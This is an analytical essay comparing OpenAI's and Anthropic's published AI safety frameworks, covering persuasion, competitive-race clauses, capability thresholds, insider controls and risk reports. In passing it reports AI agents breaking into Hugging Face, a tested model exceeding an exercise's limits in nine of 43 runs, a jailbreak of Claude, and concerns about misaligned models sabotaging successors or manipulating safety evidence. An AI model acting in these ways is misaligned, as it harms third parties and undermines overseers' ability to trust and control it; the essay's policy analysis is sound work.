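OpenAI gives three reasons for the change. First, it already has rules and staff for the problem. It bans using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Second, OpenAI believes that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". Third, it says that persuasion risks do not fit the framework's criteria.

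With this removal, OpenAI openly excluded the risk from the framework and passed it on to be handled elsewhere. OpenAI names some work of its own on the societal side. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, and it supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California. These measures can help people recognise a fake video, but they do much less about a chatbot that changes someone's mind in an open conversation, which was the capability the 2023 levels described.

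OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. The passage refers to the definition of severe harm, so the problem may be severity. Mowshowitz thinks the only technical explanation is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Neither explanation fully accounts for the decision, because OpenAI created the Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet the criteria, and it left persuasion out of those too. To leave it out of both groups, OpenAI would have to think persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm, which is hard to reconcile with what it wrote about nation-states sixteen months earlier.

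OpenAI mainly dropped persuasion of the public and moved some other parts of the old persuasion category elsewhere. In 2023, it counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as part of persuasion. Version 2 puts deceiving the people who oversee a model under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under long-range autonomy.

Shyam Krishna of the policy research institute RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue or a matter for its usage rules, and said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics. Brookings Institution fellow Courtney Radsch objected that the decision ignores context, since persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that detects manipulated media, called the change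 a mistake because models are becoming more persuasive.

Mowshowitz objects to the criteria themselves. People usually recover from a bad decision by noticing it and changing their minds, but a sufficiently persuasive system could prevent that, making the harm irremediable even though it was gradual. He also does not see how society could cope with a model at the old critical level, even with advance warning. He thinks OpenAI is assuming that persuasion will always be like ordinary, reversible propaganda.

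OpenAI answered through safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal, who told Axios that the framework is for catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". A researcher outside the company, whom Goldman and Kahn quote anonymously, also defended the change. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is difficult to test before release and harder to define than a weapons attack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention a Cornell and MIT study in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

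These arguments are fairly convincing for models about as persuasive as a good columnist, because opponents can answer such models and the risk depends mostly on who uses them and for what. The arguments are weaker for the higher levels. Terms of service do little about a misaligned model that is itself persuading people, and difficulty in testing is a reason to do research, as OpenAI decided for nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind has since set a threshold for harmful manipulation, so at least one competitor thinks it can define the danger. A Research Category would have demanded little of OpenAI and would have committed it to keep studying the risk.

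OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The document sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous models for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and again argues that measures after release may work better than tests before it.

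The compliance document also uses California's far lower minimum of 50 deaths or $1 billion. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's minimums are 40 times California's for deaths and 200 times for money. OpenAI notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Slow job loss is still out of scope under the lower minimum, because the deaths or losses must come from a single incident. OpenAI instead addresses work and the economy in its public policy agenda (2026), alongside deepfakes and under a separate heading from frontier model safety.

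### What competitors' models change

Competition enters the Preparedness Framework through a section on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what other developers' systems already pose. A competitor might release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The world would then be more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model would achieve less. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its requirements for that capability on three conditions:

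- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to support this.

The clause has some logic, since a refusal from OpenAI's model will not stop a determined attacker if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But it changes the standard of comparison. When OpenAI decides whether to track a risk, it compares its model with the tools of 2021, so that the spread of AI cannot make the danger seem smaller. Under the clause, it may instead compare the model with what competitors have already released when deciding how much protection is needed. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its normal reviews of whether safeguards are sufficient.

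The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as other developers become more careless, which is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Suppose five companies protect their models equally well and one of them drops its safeguards. Each of the other four can truthfully say that relaxing its own a little would add little risk. If they all do so, an attacker who is cut off by one company has four more to try, and it becomes harder to restore the old standard. The requirement to remain more protective than the competitor stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the competitor's level, but the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI can lower them.

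Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in response to the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Mowshowitz was less hostile. He liked the duty to acknowledge a change publicly because it would draw attention to the company that had behaved recklessly, and he wanted OpenAI to have to name that company. He also saw that two labs could each claim to be the more careful and both lower their safeguards, so he suggested that a trusted third party make the comparison.

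The clause lets OpenAI respond to a race but does nothing to slow one down. To slow a race, OpenAI relies on the shared limits it proposes in its essays and on government measures that "shift incentives", which it asks for in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. Sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High.

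OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It said it needed a broader approach because of Astra's results and because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, though Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

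The designation followed on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned for the same two dangers as in version 2, malicious users and a misaligned model, and concluded its safeguards were sufficient. By then it had restarted the large training run. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with more limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

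The framework clearly had some effect, since OpenAI delayed a valuable product and cited a threshold it had published in advance when it publicly explained the delay. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not define those safeguards. OpenAI therefore had four weeks from the first warning to set the standard and judge whether it had met it. Mowshowitz had warned in 2025 that the company needed to decide how it would respond to Critical capabilities before a model reached them.

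It is also unclear who now implements the framework. The 2023 version made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for doing the research, running the tests and maintaining the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

OpenAI had apparently not published a third version by early December 2026, so the three Tracked Categories and five criteria still stood. The rewrite may leave them unchanged. OpenAI says it aims to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment and to take better account of future models and the environments in which they work. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November, follows the same plan, with sections on research, use inside the company and release to customers. OpenAI is extending the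 framework to earlier stages of a model's lifecycle, where the Hugging Face break-in began, but it has not announced plans to reconsider persuasion or harm that builds up slowly.

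## Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety"

OpenAI's criteria tend to screen out harm that builds up slowly. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* sets no minimum level of harm and declares nothing out of scope. Anthropic published the essay in March 2023, the month after OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond". The essay gives two reasons for worrying about AI, alignment and the disruption of work and politics, but most of the research it describes concerns alignment.

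### Two risks that compound

Anthropic explains the alignment problem with a chess analogy. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can't easily spot a grandmaster's. People may likewise fail to notice what is wrong with an AI system that is much more competent than they are. If its goals conflicted with human interests, the consequences "could be dire".

The other risk is disruption, which Anthropic does not treat as a side effect of misaligned AI. It expects rapid AI progress to change employment, economies and the balance of power within and between nations, and says these changes "could be catastrophic in their own right".

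Disruption could also make it harder to build AI carefully. Anthropic fears that competitive races will lead companies or nations to deploy systems that are not yet trustworthy. Such a system might strategically pursue dangerous goals or make an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. In either case the harm would have a structural cause, as in the Uber crash. Anthropic writes that the two risks will "compound on each other" in ways that are hard to anticipate, but it does not work through an example.

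### Where the research goes

Five of Anthropic's six research areas are about training models or understanding them. In mechanistic interpretability, which Anthropic calls a "big, risky bet", researchers try to turn a neural network's computations into algorithms that people can read and check. Scalable oversight, like OpenAI's plan for alignment, uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. Process-oriented learning rewards a model for following steps that people understand, rather than for reaching a result by any means. Work on generalization tries to trace a model's behavior back to its training data, for example to find out whether a deceptive answer merely repeats training text. Finally, researchers train small models to be deceptive, to study deception in systems too weak to do much harm.

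Disruption falls under the sixth area, "Societal impacts and evaluations". The finished work that Anthropic cites there is also mostly about models. It covers how abruptly new abilities appear as models grow, how to provoke offensive answers, and whether a model can follow an instruction to be less biased. Anthropic says it is also studying economic impact, which does bear on disruption, but it mentions no project on the balance of power between nations. The research is meant to give policymakers and other researchers "insights and tools", so Anthropic would measure the effects and leave most of the response to others.

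Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic sorts all its research into three types: making models more capable, making them better aligned, and checking whether they really are aligned. A study of AI's effect on employment fits none of these. Counting research areas is a crude measure, since Anthropic gives no budgets or staff numbers, but disruption clearly gets much less attention in the research plan than in the essay's account of the risks.

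### The three scenarios

Anthropic did not know how hard alignment would turn out to be, so it planned for a range of possibilities.

In the *optimistic* scenario, existing methods are largely good enough, so a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely. These methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. The main remaining dangers are toxic output, deliberate misuse, and harm from widespread automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic says that in this case it "may also pivot our efforts to help policymakers" with some of the structural risks.

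In the *intermediate* scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and share these methods with other developers. Refining techniques like Constitutional AI might be enough if the problem is fairly easy, but if it is harder, interpretability is Anthropic's most promising option.

In the *pessimistic* scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they should not build one. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety methods do not work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the situation were slightly less bad, the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

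The essay gives no probabilities for its scenarios. When readers on the forum LessWrong asked for some, an Anthropic employee declined to give official ones but said that views inside the company averaged out to roughly equal weight on all the possibilities. If the three scenarios are about equally likely, the turn towards structural risk has only about a one-in-three chance of happening.

Anthropic's turn to structural risk might also come late. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and concludes that it should act as if it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it is not. A company that followed this rule might not feel free to turn to structural risk until such systems were already putting people out of work. The plan therefore defers this work until a condition that is hard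 to meet has been met, and even then Anthropic says only that it "may" act.

Anthropic was already talking to policymakers. Jack Clark, who led its policy team, told LessWrong readers that the essay was long and that adding policy would have felt "inelegant / orthogonal". His team explained to officials how AI systems improve as they grow, pushed for better safety measurements at the US standards agency NIST, and answered requests for advice. This work was useful, but none of it directly addressed unemployment or the distribution of power. It is also odd to call policy "orthogonal" if the two risks compound.

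### Does structural risk matter less when alignment is hard?

Anthropic says that structural risk would be one of the biggest risks left if catastrophic safety failures were very unlikely. This means structural risk would rank higher among the remaining risks, but it does not mean the risk itself would be larger. To justify its plan, Anthropic needs the stronger claim that a major effort on structural risk can wait until alignment turns out to be easy.

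This is doubtful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that when alignment is easy, a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a hurried one has a 2% chance, and that when alignment is harder, the chances are 10% and 40%. Ending the race would remove one percentage point of risk in the easy case and thirty in the harder one. If alignment is impossible, one developer's caution doesn't help if another builds the system anyway, so every developer has to stop. Racing therefore does the most damage in the scenarios where Anthropic does not mention turning to structural risk.

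Anthropic's plan to sound the alarm in the pessimistic scenario depends on solving a structural problem, because an alarm only helps if governments and rival companies can respond to it together. One LessWrong reader complained that Anthropic planned to keep building larger models to sound the alarm, but had said little about how that would work or how it would avoid building something uncontrollable first.

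There is still a good case for Anthropic's ordering, because some structural risks do shrink when alignment is hard. The autocratic regime that OpenAI feared, for example, would need systems that obey it. Companies would presumably also replace fewer workers if they could not rely on the systems. Alignment research can also make a race between developers less dangerous. Anthropic points out that the same methods often make models both safer and more useful, which gives competitors a commercial reason to adopt them. If being careful had almost no downside, developers would gain little by skipping precautions. Anthropic's many machine learning researchers are also better at studying models than at designing policies such as unemployment insurance.

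The ordering is therefore reasonable for the seizure of power and perhaps for job loss, but not for racing. Anthropic has since moved closer to treating the problems together. In June 2026, the company said it would be good to be able to slow or pause frontier development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Under this proposal, society could get more time to adapt before alignment is solved.

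### Misuse and other gaps that early readers noticed

Anthropic mentions misuse by name only once, in the list of dangers that would remain in the optimistic scenario. It appears there next to toxicity, as an extension of an existing problem. Elsewhere Anthropic notes that surprising capabilities "might be used in problematic ways", but it does not discuss terrorists, criminals or governments that might want to do harm. The essay looks so comprehensive that a reader could easily miss how little it covers misuse.

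In *Anthropic*, a note last updated in April 2023, Matuschak objected that the two-part model seemed to ignore "bad people doing bad things" completely. He considered such misuse more pressing at the time than alignment failures. Anthropic was aware of the danger. Clark recalled tricking Claude, the company's model, into playing along with a question about how to make rabies airborne during a demonstration to a group in Congress. The company later acted on misuse through its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it added protections against biological weapons in 2025.

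Matuschak also had "zero faith" in the societal-impacts program. His impression was that Anthropic lacked connections to the professions it would need, but he acknowledged that he might not know the right people there, so this is weak evidence against the team. Anthropic has since created an Economic Index, which shows almost in real time how people in different industries use its models, and an advisory council to help interpret it. These steps answer part of his doubt, although measuring job losses does not prevent them.

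His objection about incentives is stronger. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have reasons to speed up, and the essay does not explain why they would resist. Several LessWrong readers had the same worry. One thought Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up AI progress by competing, and that Anthropic should make slowing the race a top priority. Another gave Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, although an earlier release could have attracted a great deal of investment. A reader who much preferred Anthropic's strategy to OpenAI's still thought Altman had said more about who would own AGI and what part democracies would play.

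### "The Adolescence of Technology"

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much fuller account of the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a "country of geniuses" appearing in a data center around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and who think and act much faster than people. He then lists five things a national security adviser should worry about.

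| Category | The danger | What Amodei proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | AI systems pursue aims of their own and overpower people | Better training, interpretability, monitoring and disclosure by developers; transparency laws |
| Misuse for destruction | Terrorists or lone attackers kill on a huge scale, above all with biological weapons | Filters on models; transparency laws, then narrower rules; defenses such as faster vaccines |
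| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI to dominate its own people or other countries | No chip sales to China's ruling party; AI for the defense of democracies; limits on its use at home; an international taboo |
| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment, and fortunes large enough to control politics | Better data; support for employees; philanthropy; progressive taxation |
| Indirect effects | Very fast progress has harmful side effects, such as addiction to AI or a loss of purpose | Trustworthy AI that helps people anticipate the problems |

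Misuse, which the 2023 essay barely mentioned, now makes up two of the five categories. Amodei explains that mass killing has so far required both skill and motive, and that people with the skill seldom have the motive. AI could give a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a trained virologist. Anthropic therefore runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and the filters account for nearly 5% of some models' running costs. Amodei fears that competitors will remove their filters to save money, so this danger is partly structural.

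The seizure of power now ranks beside misalignment. Amodei worries about it "likely substantially more" than about destruction by individuals and small groups, and he thinks preventing a global totalitarian dictatorship should be one of the highest priorities. He is most afraid of the Chinese Communist Party, but he also names democratic governments and AI companies, though he finds it "somewhat awkward" to name the companies. He writes that AI companies could use their products to brainwash users and that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for them. He suggests that companies might publicly promise not to do such things, which partly answers Matuschak's question about why anyone should trust Anthropic.

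Economic disruption has also become a full category. Amodei expects AI to displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He doubts that people can move to other work, as farm workers once moved to factories, because AI will be good at the new jobs too. He also worries about democracy, since governments have to listen to ordinary people partly because the economy cannot run without them, and they would lose this leverage if AI did the work.

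Economic disruption still ranks somewhat below misalignment and the seizure of power. Amodei treats those two as security risks, and turns to the economy only after setting security risks aside or assuming that they "have been solved". He begins his sections on destructive misuse and on indirect effects in a similar way. SiliconANGLE (2026) read this as a sequence in which people need to focus on misuse once they are sure that AI will not go rogue, while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed job loss first among his warnings. The assumptions are probably just a way to examine one danger at a time, because Amodei says near the end that humanity has to deal with all of them at once.

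Amodei also describes how the risks compound, which Anthropic had left vague in 2023. Commercial competition will make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", and he sees legislation as the only solution. Unemployment could force people to face the other dangers amid public anger or even civil unrest. Some remedies also conflict. He acknowledges a tension between building AI carefully and staying ahead of autocracies, which OpenAI's 2023 essay did not discuss. He adds that the tools a democracy needs to defend itself could be turned on its own citizens. An overreaction to the threat of bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state. A company that tried to solve alignment before addressing the other risks would face all of these problems along the way.

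In January, Amodei thought that stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". The most he could imagine was denying autocracies chips for a few years, so that democracies could use their lead to be more careful. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused him of narrowing the range of possible actions and attacking anyone who spoke too plainly. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei called transparency laws, export controls and data on jobs "not enough".

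Amodei changed his mind about slowing down in autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for slower progress in capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption together as risks that a commercial race can make worse. He wants the extra time mainly for alignment and safeguards, but also for society to deliberate.

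Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This resembles the pessimistic scenario of 2023, but Anthropic then meant to act as if it might be in that scenario until it had evidence to the contrary, whereas Amodei now starts from the belief that safe AI is possible. As a first step towards a speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

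## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and what it asks of the whole industry

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, regardless of what other developers did. Version 3 replaced this promise with two lists, one of measures Anthropic will take and one of measures it thinks every leading developer should take. The latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

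### From a promise to a recommendation

Anthropic's old policy defined levels of capability and paired each with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The protections against biological weapons that Anthropic added in 2025 are part of ASL-3, the third level.

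The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put this condition in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding.

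Before Version 3, Anthropic started from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also makes recommendations for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is the same collective action problem that underlies OpenAI's call for shared limits, in which a developer that holds back alone falls behind. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while its rivals carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

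Whether Anthropic would reduce risk by stopping depends on how its rivals respond. As an invented example, suppose four rivals each add three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and Anthropic adds one, for a total of 13. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 12. But if its customers and investors move to the rivals, and each rival speeds up and adds four points instead, the total rises to 16. Anthropic does not estimate the size of this effect. It would also have to consider how much it speeds up its rivals by staying in the race. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

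This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because one careful developer could not remove it. Yet the policy sets no threshold or safeguards specific to it, and mentions it mainly as a reason for Anthropic to promise less.

Anthropic hopes to spread its recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying. For example, Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that cost little to copy, such as publishing a risk assessment. It is less likely to work for a long pause, since a rival that copied it would lose money too.

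### What Anthropic promises if competitors are careful

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic would do more. Two involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
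- *Every competitor is careful.* Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their overall level of safety, and will delay its own work if necessary.
- *One competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

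These commitments do not cover a close race between careful and careless companies. Suppose Anthropic and two other developers are about to automate their research. Anthropic and one competitor have excellent safeguards, while the third developer has almost none. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. A race is also most dangerous in this situation. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and since version 3.1 it has stated explicitly that it remains free to do so.

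OpenAI's marginal-risk clause lets it lower its safeguards after a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic never promised the stronger safeguards, so it can operate without them whether or not a competitor has released such a model.

### The four thresholds

The main part of the policy is a table with a row for each capability threshold. In shortened form, it looks like this:

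| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans | What Anthropic recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use one | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
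| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Take the place of rare experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Apply equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
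| Automated research | Do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed it up | Security projects, activity logs, alignment tests and published reports | Strong arguments about users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves |

The first two rows are about misuse. The ASL-3 protections include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on users who receive exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI of 2023, much as OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021.

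The third row covers misalignment. In the near term, Anthropic is mainly concerned with AI systems that leading developers use extensively inside their own companies. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence people use to judge the successor's safety. The row also covers a system that somebody deliberately directs towards sabotage, so it overlaps with misuse. The row has become more important in practice only recently. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) said that the policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with human misuse.

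Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own industry recommendations for known weapons and misaligned AI, but does not guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons, and for automated research it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. Its own plans and its recommendations therefore differ most for some of the most dangerous models. For example, the old policy's plan for more capable models included security that could keep government hackers from stealing them, but GovAI points out that this now appears only among the recommendations.

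### Automated research across the three columns

This threshold concerns AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as such fields, but for now it tests only whether models can automate AI research. A model that designs better models could also very quickly lead to the other dangers in the table.

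The threshold is met if models might be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year.

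Anthropic narrowed the second test in July. If AI tools only kept research progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though AI would be contributing a great deal. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not suggest. Researchers could therefore come to depend heavily on AI without crossing the threshold.

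Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, regular tests of its models' alignment, and reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also promises an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior. Another goal was to find ways around its own safeguards better than the outsiders it rewards for finding them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company achieved this goal for its chemical and biological weapons filters in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. The Roadmap's goals are public but not binding.

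Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that every AI developer make three strong arguments. The first is that its models will not make any user or thief, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the developer's own staff, even those with the highest level of access, will not be able to cause one either. The third is that the models do not have dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by themselves. Since AI may have done much of the analysis behind these arguments, people also need to check whether it has manipulated the evidence.

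Anthropic could finish every project in its plan and still be unable to make the three arguments that its industry-wide recommendation requires. Even then, the policy would not require the company to stop unless one of the situations in the appendix applied.

The row also addresses the balance of power less than its opening suggests. Anthropic uses this structural danger to decide which models need attention, but then mostly proposes safeguards against misuse (by thieves, malicious users and disloyal staff) and misalignment. Even if nobody steals or misuses the model and it does exactly what its developers want, the company that owns it, or that company's government, could still gain an enormous lead in weapons or energy. Other states might react to that lead much as they would to the loss of their nuclear deterrent in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example.

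### Insiders, up to the chief executive

Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that the risk of biological weapons came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to that risk.

That reasoning does not work for AI that can automate research, because one person with full access could have the equivalent of a very large staff. Anthropic therefore recommends controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". A company would need rules for internal use, and monitoring or divided access to stop even its most senior people from breaking them. For example, if several people had to approve every change to the next model's training, an executive could not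 make it secretly loyal to himself alone.

In this provision, Anthropic treats its own leadership as a possible threat, which OpenAI does not do in its Preparedness Framework. The provision would also put into practice Amodei's warning that AI companies might seize power. However, it is listed as a recommendation. Anthropic's own plan includes searching its logs for concerning behavior by insiders, but does not promise controls that would stop the chief executive.

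Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. They must send their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees see the full assessment, and staff can report violations anonymously. These measures make abuse harder to hide, but they may not prevent it.

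### What has no row

Cyberattack has no row in the table, although OpenAI tracks it and paused work on Astra because of it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy did not make it a formal category either, but they listed it as a capability under "active assessment". GovAI notes that in version 3 Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have concluded that these dangers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

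Anthropic protects its models against use in cyberattacks, but not through this policy. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) mentions that Anthropic releases general models such as Claude Fable 5 with cyber safeguards. In that incident, the UK's AI Security Institute tested another model, Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. California's SB 53 also covers some cyberattacks, and Anthropic addresses the law's definitions in a separate compliance framework.

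Persuasion has no row either. Anthropic mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do to its users or to the evidence about its safety, and does not discuss a government using a model to sway another country's voters. The Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules for customers, presumably covers such uses, since Anthropic says that the Usage Policy and its societal impacts research "address other concerns". OpenAI at least gave reasons for removing persuasion, whereas Anthropic's policy does not mention the omission.

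Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately doesn't specify a number of deaths or dollars. Unlike OpenAI, it does not require the harm to be sudden or impossible to remedy, so mass unemployment that brought down governments could qualify. But the policy sets no threshold for unemployment, and Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. It is open about this limit and points to its other work, but it doesn't say which problems that work has to solve. For example, researchers can measure job losses without Anthropic having any duty to act on what they find.

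### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic mainly replaced the old promise with a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If it proceeds partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe how it compares with those companies and what it has done to alert the public. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

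Outside review is compulsory if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits too much for the public to judge its conclusions. Anthropic did not wait for either condition to be met. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, reviewed Anthropic's argument in the February 2026 report that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

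The second report followed in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months. These filters are among the few safeguards that Anthropic promises regardless of what its competitors do. The discovery is embarrassing, but the public knows about it because Anthropic disclosed it. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other incidents from the report, including one in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

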